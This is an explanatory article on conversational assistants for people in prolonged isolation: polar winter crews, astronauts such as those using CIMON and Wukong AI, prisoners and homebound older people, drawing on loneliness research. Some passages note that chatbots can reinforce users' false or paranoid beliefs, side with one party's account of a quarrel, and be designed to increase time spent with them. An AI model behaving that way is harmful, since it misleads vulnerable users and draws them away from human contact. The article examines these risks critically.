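# Conversational AI for people in prolonged isolation

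## What isolation is and what a conversational assistant can offer

Conversational AI for people in prolonged isolation is software that a person talks with, by text or voice, while cut off from ordinary company for weeks, months or years. Its actual and likely users include crews who winter in Antarctica, crews on real and simulated space missions, prisoners in solitary confinement, and older people who seldom or never leave home. An assistant (any AI system that a person converses with) can give these people information, practical help and something like company when nobody else is free. It can also replace human contact. The central question about such systems is when support becomes an unhealthy substitute, and the answer depends a good deal on where the person is.

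Concordia, a French-Italian research station high on the Antarctic ice, houses up to 80 people in summer, but by February only about 12 remain, according to ESA's *20 years in Antarctica* (2025). They can expect no supplies or evacuation for the next nine months, as ENEA's *Space* explains. A technician who stays can't get away from the same eleven or so colleagues during that time, and nobody new can join them.

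An 84-year-old widow whose bad hip keeps her indoors can be isolated even if her telephone works and half the town could reach her in twenty minutes, if few people call and fewer visit. Her situation is fairly common. The OECD reports that 11% of older people never meet friends in person in a typical year, more than double the rate in the general population.

The same assistant could affect the technician and the widow differently. If the technician spends every evening with it, the technician will spend less time with eleven colleagues, and they all depend on one another. If the widow talks to it all afternoon, she may lose nothing, because nobody was going to ring. But she may also stop ringing her sister, or the local council may decide that she no longer needs her weekly visitor.

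### Isolation and loneliness

Social isolation means having little actual contact with other people. Loneliness is the painful sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. The World Health Organization makes the same distinction in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), which announced the report of its Commission on Social Connection. An outsider can measure isolation by counting hours, visits or calls, but has to ask people whether they are lonely. *Age Cymru Appeal as Older People in Wales Face Christmas Alone* (Clarke-Wildeman, 2026) gives a charity's figure of 29,000 older people in Wales who will see or speak to no one on Christmas Day, which measures isolation but not how many of them will mind it.

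Being alone and being lonely can each occur without the other. Kelly Haston belonged to the first crew of CHAPEA, a NASA programme in which four volunteers live for 378 days in a mock Mars habitat in Houston. Haston got on well with the other three and could have put up with another year of the restrictions, but missed people outside, telling reporters "you miss your people so much" (Mars Daily). Michael Collins, by contrast, orbited the Moon alone while the other two Apollo 11 astronauts were on its surface, and each pass behind the Moon cut off his radio for about forty minutes. In NASA's *CHAPEA 2* (2026), a podcast with the programme's second crew, flight engineer James Spicer recalls that Collins rather enjoyed the silence because it was the one time he did not have to talk to mission control. Such short silences prove little about a winter alone, but plenty of people who live alone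 for years also like it.

Surveys show that isolation and loneliness often occur separately, though they disagree about how much the two overlap. Hale, Lorenti and Cunningham (2025), in *Disentangling social isolation, loneliness, and later-life cognitive function for older adults*, analysed 137,653 interviews with 30,421 Americans aged 50 to 94. In their data, 45% of the interviews reporting loneliness were with people who did not count as isolated, and in about seven in ten interviews with isolated people, the person was not lonely. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a British study of about 4,500 people who were isolated, lonely or both, and only about 9% were both. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies measure the two conditions. Hale and colleagues asked a single yes-or-no question about loneliness in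 the past week, and they scored isolation on an eight-point index that includes having no partner, not using email, poor hearing and little volunteering. The index does not count telephone calls, so a widow who phones her sister every day could still score as isolated.

The WHO Commission estimates that loneliness affects one person in six and links it to more than 871,000 deaths a year. This link doesn't show that loneliness caused all of those deaths, because poor health also makes people lonely. The Commission has less data on isolation, which it estimates affects up to one in three older adults. By contrast, WHO's *Reducing social isolation and loneliness among older people* puts loneliness in the same age group at about 11.8%.

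An assistant might ease loneliness without reducing isolation, so it matters which of them does the harm. Hale and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how older people's scores on memory and counting tests would change if they were less isolated. They estimated that only 6% of the harm from isolation came through loneliness. If that is right, a device that made the widow feel better without bringing her any visits or calls would leave most of the risk to her memory in place. However, the estimate comes from simulations on survey data, and the isolation index combines company with hearing and mobility, so it can't be used to tell which of these matters.

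### How researchers measure loneliness

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. In *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults*, Bergsträsser, Schmahl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 79 studies and found that 55 used the scale, 32 of them in its full version. The full version has 20 items, such as "I have nobody to talk to", which respondents rate from 1 (never) to 4 (often or always). For nine of the items, a high rating indicates less loneliness, so researchers reverse those ratings before adding up all 20. The total ranges from 20 to 80, and higher scores mean more loneliness. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale* found the eight-item and three-item versions satisfactory too.

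The scale is dependable for a questionnaire. *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996) reports an internal consistency of .89 to .94, where 1 means that all the items move together perfectly, and a correlation of .73 between people's scores a year apart. However, the scale has no agreed threshold for high loneliness. *Frailty Assessment and Its Impact on Loneliness among Older Adults*, a study of people receiving health care at home, counts any score above 43 as high, while *Prevalence and predictors of loneliness among university students* sets the line at 60. A score of 50 is therefore high in the first study but normal in the second. Some researchers also number the answers from 0, as in *The MIPAM trial*, a Danish study plan, so that totals for the same 20 items range from 0 to 60.

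Any trial of an assistant faces two further difficulties in measuring loneliness. The first is bias in self-reports. Bergsträsser and colleagues rated all 24 randomized trials in their review at high risk of bias, mainly because participants reported their own loneliness while knowing which treatment they had received. Someone who has just received a friendly talking device, and perhaps likes the researcher who brought it, may well report less loneliness than they feel. The second is that loneliness scores can fall without any increase in human contact. A woman who chats with an assistant every day might stop agreeing that she has nobody to talk to, although she sees no more people than before. Researchers would need a separate count of visits and calls to tell whether her human contact had risen, held steady or fallen.

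### Four settings compared

Crews choose their isolation. ESA's doctor at Concordia applies for the post and goes through a year of selection and training. Medical officer Ellen Ellis described the second CHAPEA crew, which came out on 31 October 2026, as "living in captivity of our own free will" (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA’s simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). Crews also know roughly when their isolation will end. Astronauts on the International Space Station can leave early, as one crew did in January 2026 in the station's first medical evacuation (SpaceDaily).

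Prisoners in solitary confinement do not choose their isolation. The *UN Standard Minimum Rules on the Treatment of Prisons* (2015) defines solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and calls it prolonged when it exceeds 15 consecutive days. In the United States it can last from days to decades, according to Solitary Watch's *Solitary Confinement in the United States*.

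Homebound people have no set date when their isolation will end. Researchers commonly define them as people who went out once a week or less in the past month, as in *Associations of Homebound State in Older Adults With Neighborhood Social Cohesion*. Semi-homebound people need help or struggle to get out. *Digital Divide Among Homebound and Semi-Homebound Older Adults* cites a 2019 estimate that the two groups together made up 16.2% of people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people.

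| Setting | Chosen or imposed | End | Who else is present | Can distant people be reached? | Who usually controls the assistant and its records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar winter crew | Chosen | Fixed by the season, with no early exit | About a dozen colleagues | Yes, but nobody can visit | The institute that runs the station |
| Space or simulated space crew | Chosen | Planned in advance; early return sometimes possible | A few crewmates | Near real time in Earth orbit; long delays on a simulated Mars mission | The space agency or the research team |
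| Solitary confinement | Imposed | Often open | Almost nobody; staff at the door | As far as the prison permits | The prison or its contractor |
| Homebound older people | Imposed by illness, disability or frailty | Usually open | Often nobody; sometimes a spouse or carer | Yes, if somebody answers | The company that supplies it, sometimes with a family or care agency |

The reasons why distant people are hard to reach differ more than the table can show. A simulated Mars mission reproduces the physical limits on communication between planets. A message takes between 3 and 23 minutes each way, and nothing gets through for about two weeks while the Sun stands between the planets. Loggins (2026), in *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, notes that the crew went the whole 378 days without a real-time call to family or friends. In a prison, the authorities decide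 how much contact to allow. The UN rules do not allow them to ban family contact as a punishment, and permit limits on the means of contact only for a set time and only as far as security and order strictly require. The widow faces neither kind of barrier, but still gets no calls.

### What an assistant does

A present-day assistant uses a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a passage. When a person types or speaks, the software sends the model those words, the earlier conversation and some standing instructions from the developer. The model then builds a reply a small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. The second CHAPEA crew had a much simpler program that read aloud messages written by people at mission control in Houston, and they joked that no Mars mission was complete without a talking computer. An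 assistant composes its own replies and can keep doing so for as long as the person wants to talk.

Talking to the model does not ordinarily change it. To remember a user, the software usually saves notes or old transcripts and gives the model the relevant ones next time. If an assistant asks the widow how her hip appointment went, the appointment is mentioned in a saved file. These files make conversation far less tedious, but somebody holds them. The technician's complaints about the station leader may be stored on the employer's computer, and a prisoner's complaints may be stored on the prison's.

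Some assistants also start conversations. A timer or sensor prompts the software to request an opening remark from the model, so a widow might hear "good morning" when she comes into the kitchen. This may be the most useful feature for someone who has got out of the habit of talking. It is also the feature developers can most easily use to increase the time people spend with the product.

Most assistants send each message to a distant data centre. With a delay of 22 minutes each way, a reply from an assistant on Earth would take at least 44 minutes, as long as a reply from a person there. A Mars crew would therefore need a model running on a computer inside the habitat, which would answer at once, even during the blackout, when no person outside could.

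A companion is an assistant designed for a continuing, emotionally supportive relationship. It may use the same underlying model as a general assistant, which people mostly use for individual tasks. The developer of a companion gives it a name and a steady personality, relies more on memory, and writes instructions that favour warmth and questions about feelings. The boundary between companions and general assistants is loose, because people also confide in general assistants. People may attribute feelings to either kind (anthropomorphism) and may form an attachment to either, meaning a bond in which they seek closeness for comfort and suffer if they lose it.

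WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025) divides social connection into structure (how many people one knows and how often one is in touch), function (the support one gives and receives) and quality (how the relationships feel). An assistant adds nobody to the structure, although it can prompt the user to call someone. It does better on function because it can give some support, such as explaining a letter from the hospital or keeping someone company through a bad night. But it cannot carry the shopping upstairs, and it has no troubles of its own for the user to help with. As for quality, many people find the conversations warm. The WHO summary mentions chatbots among the tools for people who cannot leave home and calls for more research into which of them help and which harm.

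### Supplement and substitution

Support is a supplement when it increases a person's human contact or leaves it unchanged. For example, the widow's assistant might mention that it is her sister's birthday, prompting her to call her sister and talk for half an hour. An hour's chat with the assistant about the crossword is also a supplement if no one would have called that day.

Substitution by the user occurs when a person talks to the assistant instead of to people who are available. An example is the technician who takes dinner back to the bunk each night to talk to an AI companion while the others eat together. During the Mars blackout, a crew member who talked to an assistant about home would not have been replacing a call home, since there were no calls, but might well have been replacing a conversation with one of the three people in the habitat.

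Isolated crews can talk less with people outside even when they have no chatbot to talk to instead. In SIRIUS-19, a four-month simulated Moon mission in 2019, researchers recorded 11 hours of conversation between the crew and outside observers in the first ten days and only 77 minutes in the last ten, as ScienceBlog reported. Today's assistants did not yet exist. The researchers had introduced a communications delay on day 11, which may explain part of the drop, and crews may also turn inward as the weeks pass. If the crew had had chatbots, the drop could easily have been attributed to the chatbots. A study of whether chatbots replace human contact therefore needs to include a similar group without chatbots.

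Substitution by the provider occurs when an institution offers the assistant in place of human contact it could or should supply. A prison might put a chatbot on tablets in its isolation cells and then cut the weekly round by mental health staff. Prisoners would lose that contact even if they liked the chatbot and used it sensibly, and its advice to seek out other people would be useless to them. Institutions that care for older people can make the same substitution, and it may be a poor one. Bergsträsser and colleagues found that group meetings and other community programmes tended to reduce loneliness more than technology did, although their review left out studies of people with particular illnesses, and so probably many of the homebound.

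Family cases are harder to classify. When a daughter calls less often because her mother "has someone to talk to now," the case is closer to substitution by the provider, even though the daughter is not an institution, because the mother did not choose to lose the calls.

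## An Antarctic winter at Concordia Station

In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments*, Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues (2026) used questionnaires and wearable sensors to follow the 12 members of a recent winter crew at Concordia for ten months. The crew grew lonelier over the months, even though they had company at every meal. More time close to others went with more conflict and suspicion in this crew, which complicates the obvious advice that a lonely crew member should put the AI assistant away and join the others.

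### One crew, four assessments

The crew consisted of French and Italian staff and a doctor from ESA, all of whom had passed medical and psychological screening. Two people left for medical reasons after the first assessment and were replaced. For two weeks in each of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, crew members wore a small sensor on the chest during the day. The sensors exchanged weak radio signals and logged a contact whenever two people faced each other within about 1 to 1.5 metres. At the end of each two-week period, the crew filled in the UCLA Loneliness Scale and questionnaires on conflict, team cohesion, their own performance and paranoid thoughts.

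The paranoia questionnaire has two halves, each scored from 16 to 80. One measures ideas of reference, the belief that other people are watching or discussing you, with items such as "I spent time thinking about crew members gossiping about me." The other measures persecutory ideation, the belief that other people mean you harm.

All six measures worsened over the winter. Each slope below is a statistical model's estimate of the average change per time step, and its interval is the range of slopes reasonably compatible with the data.

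| Measure | Possible scores | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 20 to 80 | +2.42 | 0.85 to 4.01 |
| Ideas of reference | 16 to 80 | +1.35 | 0.07 to 3.11 |
| Persecutory ideation | 16 to 80 | +2.35 | 0.33 to 4.52 |
| Conflict | 1 to 5 | +0.35 | 0.19 to 0.53 |
| Cohesion | 1 to 5 | −0.42 | −0.59 to −0.27 |
| Own performance | 1 to 5 | −0.24 | −0.48 to −0.07 |

The evidence on paranoid thoughts is the weakest. A simpler comparison of the four assessments, limited to the nine or ten people with complete answers, showed the same changes in loneliness, conflict, cohesion and performance but no significant change in either kind of paranoid thought. The researchers saw a jump between months 3 and 6 in their graphs and tested it separately. The average score for ideas of reference had risen from 18.5 to 22.4 (p = .03). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test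 of the same numbers gives about .06. Both averages are also near the bottom of the scale.

One crew member scored above 40 on both halves of the questionnaire, which counts as severe, although the rise between months 3 and 6 was still significant when that person was excluded. Sebastian Walther, a psychiatrist and one of the researchers, calls what they measured "clear paranoia" in The Star's *Prolonged isolation fosters paranoia and mistrust, finds Antarctic study* (2026), but says it is far removed from the persecution complexes of severe mental illness.

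French and Italian crew members also spent more of their time with people of their own nationality, especially in month 9. A shared language probably explains some of this, and shared work may too, since the sensors did not distinguish work from time off.

### Why more contact went with more conflict

For each assessment, the researchers added up the time each person had spent close to each of the other crew members, then compared the total with that person's average for the winter. When people spent more time than usual near others, they tended to report more conflict, more paranoid thoughts of both kinds, less cohesion and poorer work. They also tended to be lonelier, but that link fell just short of statistical significance. Because the analysis compares people with themselves at other times, it doesn't show that the most sociable crew members were the most suspicious, although The Star's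 report reads that way.

There are several possible explanations. Close contact may wear people down when they can't get away from one another, particularly if they have become suspicious and want more space. The strain may also come first, if lonely or worried people seek out company and don't get what they need from it. Cantisani and colleagues suggest that people who deal with everyone may get caught between factions. Quarrels could also add to the recorded contact, because an hour of arguing counts the same as an hour of playing cards.

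Correlations can't separate these explanations, and the sample was very small. The 48 observations were four each from the same 12 people, all in one crew. Cantisani and colleagues call their work a case study of a single group, and they cite earlier research on three South Pole crews whose relationships developed quite differently from year to year. The study also had no similar group living outside isolation for comparison.

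The sensor data have two further problems. On about 40% of days, a person's sensor recorded no contact, compared with about 10% for sensors fixed to the walls of rooms. Some people had taken their sensors off, and the doctor noticed that this sometimes coincided with a period of withdrawal. The record is therefore poorest when people were avoiding one another, which is when it matters most for judging an assistant. It is also unclear whether contact rose or fell over the winter. The researchers report in their results that daily contact time was lower in month 9 than in month 1, but write in their discussion that interactions tended to increase. If contact did increase, it could correlate with conflict only because both grew over time.

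### Winter-over syndrome and psychological hibernation

Researchers use the term winter-over syndrome for the low mood, poor sleep and difficulty adapting that many people report during the dark months. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* (Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith, 2018) reports that such problems account for 60% of all diagnoses in Antarctica. Proposed causes include the loss of daylight, which upsets the body clock, and changes in thyroid hormones in the cold.

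Some evidence supports a midwinter low. *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol* followed station staff for a year and found that average scores for depression and anxiety were significantly higher in midwinter than in summer. A crew member blogging for CIRES, an environmental research institute in Colorado, calls the condition "winter brain" and describes forgetfulness, irritability and a glazed look known as the Antarctic stare. The blog also cites a 2025 brain-imaging study of 25 people who wintered at Concordia. Grey matter shrank in several brain regions, all but one of which had recovered five months later. The scans alone don't establish that this shrinkage causes the symptoms.

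*The right stuff* (Le Roy, Martin-Krumm and colleagues, 2024), a year-long study at Dumont d'Urville, a French station on the Antarctic coast, found no such low. The researchers questioned 17 people on arrival and again in months 4, 7 and 10. In month 7, the depth of winter, the group was no worse than on arrival and reported slightly fewer negative feelings, though that difference could easily be due to chance. However, Dumont d'Urville has a much milder climate. The temperature there averaged about −10 °C over the year, while Concordia averages −51 °C and stands at 3,200 metres, where the air is thin. In interviews with 24 veterans of Antarctic stations, simulated missions and a polar trek, reported in *Living on the edge*, the worst complaints about sleep came from Concordia. Some of what people there attribute to winter may be due to altitude.

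Sandal and colleagues proposed psychological hibernation to explain what they saw in 27 people over two earlier winters at Concordia. Every month, crew members reported how often they tackled problems directly, distracted themselves, avoided problems or comforted themselves by thinking that things could be worse. All four ways of coping became less common in midwinter and then recovered, although the researchers had expected avoidance to rise as active problem-solving fell. Positive feelings followed a similar course, while negative feelings stayed low throughout. The researchers suggest that crew members were saving energy by disengaging mentally until conditions improved.

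If that is right, a quiet, flat crew member in July may be coping well. The evidence is thin, though. The researchers acknowledge that people may have been unwilling to admit distress. Mental detachment can also be a symptom of burnout. Boredom with a 47-item questionnaire might explain a dip in the answers, but it would not readily explain the recovery. The crew that Cantisani and colleagues studied got steadily worse on average instead of reaching a midwinter low, although that study measured different things, and only four times. Switching off can also be dangerous. According to the University of Manchester's *Antarctic researchers enter a state of ‘psychological hibernation’, study finds*, people in this state may react slowly when conditions change, though this matters less in a well-protected modern station than it once did.

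### The disputed third quarter

Bechtel and Berning proposed the third-quarter phenomenon in 1990. According to their theory, people in isolation feel worst just after the halfway point, however long the stay, and their spirits recover in the final quarter. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* explains that just after halfway, the novelty has gone and the end is still far off.

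The midwinter low that Sandal and colleagues found fell in the third quarter of the stay. But for a Concordia winter crew, that is also the coldest and darkest part of the year, so their study can't separate the effect of time spent at the station from that of cold and darkness. The strongest evidence against the theory that mood is worst in the third quarter is *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel* (2017), which combined 21 studies of 1,826 people. Negative mood did not peak in August and September, the third quarter of a typical deployment, and it was higher at the start of deployments than at the end.

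At Dumont d'Urville, people were more tired and in lower spirits in month 10 than on arrival. They also ate less, and got on worse with their leader than in month 4. Le Roy and colleagues count this as a third-quarter phenomenon, although month 10 of a year is in the last quarter. They gave no mood questionnaires in month 12, so we can't tell whether the low had lifted by then. A review, *The third-quarter phenomenon in Antarctic personnel*, proposes a looser version in which a bad spell often comes in the second half of the stay and may last into the final quarter. That version fits more of the data, but it is hard to disprove because it covers half the stay. The later review *Human social isolation and stress* still describes the phenomenon as controversial. So there is little reason to program an assistant to expect a slump in a particular month.

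### Unseen companions

Some isolated people have felt that they had a companion when nobody was there. In 1916, Ernest Shackleton and two shipmates crossed the mountains of South Georgia in 36 hours to get help for the rest of their expedition. All three later described feeling that someone else was walking with them. *The “Sensed Presence” in Unusual Environments* (Suedfeld, 1987) collects similar reports from lone sailors, polar explorers, mountaineers and survivors of shipwrecks and air crashes. The companion often seemed to offer help or advice. Suedfeld argues that such experiences are common in these conditions and may help people cope, though people often take them for a sign of mental illness.

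Felt presences do not always help. In an interview with Sutton (2023), *‘The mind can go so far in creating phantom others’*, the psychologist Ben Alderson-Day describes the experiences of Luke Robertson, who skied alone to the South Pole in about 40 days. One presence got Robertson moving again when he was about to give up or fall asleep, but another kept shouting his name from behind. Robertson, who has a pacemaker, knew that this second presence was not real, but feared that his heart would stop if it caught up and tapped him on the shoulder. Alderson-Day connects these experiences with monotony, exhaustion and a general proneness to hallucinations.

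Most of the reports come from people in danger or close to exhaustion, so they are limited evidence about a warm station with a cook. They do suggest that company can steady a person even when it doesn't come from another person. An assistant might have some of the same effect, with the advantage that its user can switch it off.

### Support that crews already have

Support begins with selection, when French polar candidates complete questionnaires and talk to a psychologist, who looks for disorders that would be risky during a winter. Le Roy and colleagues would like selectors to look for adaptable people as well. Among their 17 participants, those who reported ordinary levels of distress on arrival were tenser and more stressed during the year than those who reported very low levels. But the tenser group had also reported more stress on arrival, so the winter may only have preserved an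 existing difference.

The crews that Sandal and colleagues studied had only two days of psychological preparation, covering self-reflection, team building and communication problems. They then spent the winter with satellite telephones, restricted email and no internet.

Conditions have improved a good deal since then, at least at some stations. At New Zealand's Scott Base, which also has a winter crew of 12, staff learn to recognise the symptoms of seasonal depression and have light therapy lamps and vitamin D tablets, according to Solomon in *Ice and Darkness*. They used to have to book a conference room to call home, but since 2023 satellite internet has let them call from their bedrooms. A coach, James Laughlin, met the crew at the base in February and checks in by video through the winter. People who want to be alone can book a night in a hut about 5 kilometres away.

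Outside help also matters when crew members come into conflict. In 2025, a worker at SANAE IV, a South African station, allegedly threatened and assaulted other members of the nine-person winter crew. Psychologists intervened remotely and apparently restored order, according to ExplorersWeb's *Stir-Crazy in Antarctica* (2025).

In 2025, researchers at Bulgaria's St. Kliment Ohridski base in Antarctica tested AI for generating images rather than for conversation. They interviewed staff about their memories and preferences, then used a model to turn the answers into constantly changing scenes of natural landscapes or abstract versions of them. UC Santa Barbara's *New frontiers for well-being in Antarctica and isolated spaces* reports that early questionnaire results suggested a psychological benefit, but that measurements such as heart rate and brain activity had not yet been analysed. Participants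 knew the scenes were meant to help them, so favourable answers are weak evidence.

### What an assistant could add

No trial of a conversational assistant at a polar station appears to have been published, although researchers have tried assistants in orbit and in a simulated Moon base. Crews with satellite internet can presumably use ordinary chatbots on their own phones, and some probably do. How this affects a winter crew is unknown, so everything below is inferred from studies of crews without chatbots.

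The most plausible benefit is privacy. A technician at Concordia who wants to complain about a colleague has about ten other people to choose from, and all of them eat with that colleague. Even the doctor is a member of the crew, and at Scott Base the paramedic is also the cleaner. A coach on a video call is an outsider but isn't available at three in the morning. An assistant could let the technician vent for half an hour without starting a rumour. However, the technician may be safer complaining to a crewmate if the institute that runs the station can read the transcripts.

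The main danger is that an assistant could make it easier for someone to withdraw to their room, and the others might not notice for weeks that anything was wrong. The Concordia study doesn't show how hard an assistant should push against this. If close contact causes the strain, an evening alone with an assistant may help, and a reminder to join the others would be bad advice. If strained people seek company but don't find it supportive, they need better company, and an assistant could help them work out whom to approach and what to say. An assistant should therefore ask how time with the others has been going before recommending more of it. It should be more concerned about someone who has stopped coming to meals than about someone who wants a quiet night.

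Heavy use might be a warning sign, as taking off a sensor sometimes was. But if the station leader received a report of everyone's hours with the assistant, people would stop confiding in it. It might be better for the assistant to mention to the user that their use has increased and offer to help arrange a call with someone outside the station.

An assistant that translates well might help French and Italian colleagues talk to one another. But it might also offer each of them fluent conversation in their own language, giving them less reason to spend time with colleagues who speak the other.

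Quarrels are the hardest case because the assistant has only one person's account. If the technician writes that the station leader is turning everyone against him, he may leave out his own part in the quarrel. Laughlin has met the whole Scott Base crew and can hear from several of them, but an assistant in a private conversation can't check the story with anyone else. If it replies that the leader's behaviour sounds toxic, it has treated one side's account as fact, and the technician still has to live with the leader until November. The risk is greater when crew members are already starting to believe that others are talking about them, since chatbots can reinforce false beliefs. The leader may also be describing the quarrel to the same assistant and getting just as much sympathy.

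Telling the technician that he is imagining things would be no better. In a crew of 12, people do talk about one another, and the events alleged at SANAE IV show that a crew member's fear may be justified. The assistant can take his distress seriously without deciding whether he is right. It can ask what he saw or heard himself, what he concluded from it, and how the leader might describe the same week. It can also help him prepare for a calm conversation or suggest a call to a psychologist outside the station. If he reports a threat or an assault, it should stop asking about the leader's point of view and help him get to safety and tell the doctor or someone outside the station, because he can't leave the building for long and nobody can come to get him.

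## Assistants in orbit and in a simulated Moon base

Astronauts already have conversational assistants, most of which take photographs, look things up or read out instructions. Their makers have mainly tested whether they can do those jobs. Only one trial of an AI companion for space crews, with participants in Poland, seems to have produced loneliness scores.

### CIMON on the International Space Station

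CIMON, short for Crew Interactive Mobile Companion, is a floating ball that steers itself with twelve small fans. It can turn towards whoever is speaking and nod or shake in reply. The German space agency, DLR, commissioned it from Airbus, and IBM supplied the language software. On 15 November 2018 the first version assisted the ESA astronaut Alexander Gerst for 90 minutes on the International Space Station, according to DLR's *CIMON-2 makes its debut on the ISS* (2020). That version returned to Earth in August 2019, after 14 months on the station.

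A second version arrived in December 2019, and Luca Parmitano, another ESA astronaut, tried it two months later. At his command, it flew to a particular piece of laboratory equipment, took pictures and showed them to him. This version could also estimate a speaker's mood from their words and adjust its replies, but only when the astronaut switched the function on. DLR hoped such a system might one day reduce stress from isolation or tension within a crew. However, DLR did not report any measurements of stress, mood or loneliness, or how often the software judged a mood correctly.

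Airbus' *CIMON On ISS* (2021) announced up to four more astronaut missions with the robot, along with a pilot study of how people interact with it. Sharp, Kelson and colleagues' *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025) searched the literature up to April 2024 for studies that used AI or virtual reality to improve the mood of isolated crews. It found no eligible study of AI, which suggests that any mood results from the CIMON pilot had not been published by then. Loeffler's *Deep space missions will test astronauts' mental health. Could AI companions help?* (2023) calls CIMON's results mixed and likens the robot to a floating smart speaker because its replies showed so little empathy.

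More recent work has aimed to get robots to cooperate. In July 2025 the Japanese astronaut Takuya Onishi gave spoken commands to CIMON, which relayed them to Int-Ball2, a flying camera in another part of the station. The camera sent pictures to CIMON's screen so that Onishi could look for hidden objects. IBM's *German Japanese space agencies achieve robotics milestone aboard International Space Station* notes that astronauts spend about a tenth of their working time taking photographs, so a robot photographer could save them some hours a week. NASA suggests that CIMON could free crews for more important tasks and give them more time to relax. In a caption for a demonstration later that month, NASA also mentions less crew fatigue and more time for research, though the same hour can't be spent on both work and rest.

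Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, a Russian cosmonaut who landed on 26 July 2026 after eight months on the station, said that its AI systems were still on trial and had not yet become real helpers. Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, reported his remarks in *俄宇航員：國際空間站上的人工智能系統尚未真正成為乘組的助手* (2026). He thought developers would have to adapt the systems to the station's noise, its jargon and the mixture of Russian and English that crews speak. Mishearing would be a worse fault in a companion, because an astronaut can repeat a request for a photograph, but few people want to keep repeating that they are homesick.

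### Wukong AI on the Tiangong space station

China has gone further in putting a modern language model into orbit. A cargo ship delivered Wukong AI, named after the Monkey King of Chinese legend, to the Tiangong space station in July 2025. Its developers built it from a Chinese open-source model and added a store of documents on spaceflight. According to China in Space's *AI Assists Taikonauts on Tiangong*, a model on the station handles urgent questions, while a larger one on Earth provides deeper analysis, which needs more computing power than the station has.

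The day before a spacewalk that August, two of the three crew members, Chen Dong and Wang Jie, asked Wukong for the work schedule. It returned a checklist with guidance and links to the relevant files. Wang called the answer "highly comprehensive" in Xinhua's *Tiangong space station taikonauts gain AI support* (2025). The spacewalk lasted about six and a half hours and went well, but the crew had already completed two without Wukong.

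Zou Pengfei of the China Astronaut Research and Training Center told Xinhua that Wukong could improve efficiency, coordination with the ground and "in-orbit psychological support", but the report does not explain how it would provide that support. China in Space suggests that crews may feel less stress because they finish complicated tasks sooner. This is plausible and would help a tired crew, but Wukong would then be serving more as a manual than as a companion. Neither account includes any measurement of stress.

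Tiangong also has a small flying robot, Xiaohang, which takes pictures on spoken command. By August 2026 it had worked with four crews, according to CCTV News' *太空朋友圈持续扩大！机器人“小航”有多少硬核技能* (2026). The latest crew, Shenzhou-23, had been testing how people and the robot interact by touch, and engineers will use the data to plan how later robots move. People's Daily Online's *Shenzhou-23 crew conducts health and technology experiments aboard Tiangong* (2026) lists the touch tests alongside ultrasound scans and grip-strength tests. The planned upgrades, none of which is for companionship, include inspecting the cabin, tracking supplies and answering questions.

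*China's space crew assesses emergency choices, emotions in long-stay study* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the Shenzhou-23 crew also took tests of their emotional states, wearing sensors and headsets that recorded brain activity. The mission's commander, Zhu Yangzhu, is staying on for China's first year-long spaceflight. In *Chinese Astronaut Embarks on Year-long Stay in Earth Orbit* (David, 2026), Wu Dawei, a senior official at the astronaut centre, says the centre looks after Zhu's state of mind with regular psychological assessments and a reliable link to Earth, but he does not mention Wukong. Crew members can also make video calls to their families. Two new crewmates replaced Zhu's original two halfway through his stay, in November 2026, whereas nobody at Concordia gets new company in July.

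### How message delay changes the case for a companion

Astronauts in Earth orbit can talk live with people on the ground instead of an AI companion. For *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and 12 specialists in fields such as engineering and astronaut training. One instructor saw no advantage in consulting an AI during a spacewalk from the International Space Station, because the crew can immediately speak to someone on the ground whom they know and have trained with. Similarly, an astronaut who can video-call her husband has less need of a simulated listener, and an hour spent with the listener may take the place of a call.

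She could not have that call on Mars. Bensch and colleagues put the longest wait for a reply at 42 minutes. At that delay, ten exchanges that might take five minutes on the telephone would take seven hours. Families would presumably send long recorded messages instead of chatting. They could still share news and affection, but they couldn't calm someone down in the middle of a panic or hear from a pause that something was wrong.

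Gushin, Ryumin and colleagues proposed an on-board assistant in 2021 because it could answer immediately. As Sharp and colleagues describe it, a robot or virtual assistant would talk with crew members, play spoken games with them, present the news and listen supportively. It would also monitor their voices and faces for signs of distress. The proposal assumes that crew members would accept this monitoring, which is by no means certain.

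Delay also changes what the assistant can displace. There are no live calls to replace, but a crew member who has already told the assistant about her day may not bother to record a message about it. The larger risk is to conversation within the crew. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, observes that talking to people on the ground helps space station crews with tension and stress as well as with technical problems. Crews farther from Earth would have to rely more on one another. The delay therefore strengthens the case for a companion, but it also makes it more harmful if the companion keeps crewmates apart.

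Running the whole assistant on board would be difficult. CIMON depended on computers on Earth to understand speech. If Wukong went to Mars in its present form, the larger of its two models would still be on Earth, so its replies would be delayed. Bensch and colleagues interviewed an engineer who worried about finding enough electrical power and computing capacity, especially in equipment that has to withstand radiation.

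Engineers would then have to decide whether to update the model during the flight. One respondent to Anderson's survey wanted developers to freeze an AI system before launch, so that people on the ground could test an identical copy. Freezing a companion would also prevent its manner from changing suddenly mid-voyage, but the crew would be stuck with any flaw in its behavior that nobody had noticed before launch.

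### What NASA and crew members want

NASA has not ruled AI companions in or out. Alexandra Whitmire, a scientist in its Human Research Program, told Loeffler in October 2023 that a companion could join a "toolkit of countermeasures" for a Mars crew if research proved it effective. Some crew members might value it as a safe sounding board. Whitmire expected contact with family and good relations within the crew to matter more to many others, and she did not think AI could replace either. Language models have improved greatly since then, but research would still need to show that a companion helps a crew, because better conversation alone is not evidence of that.

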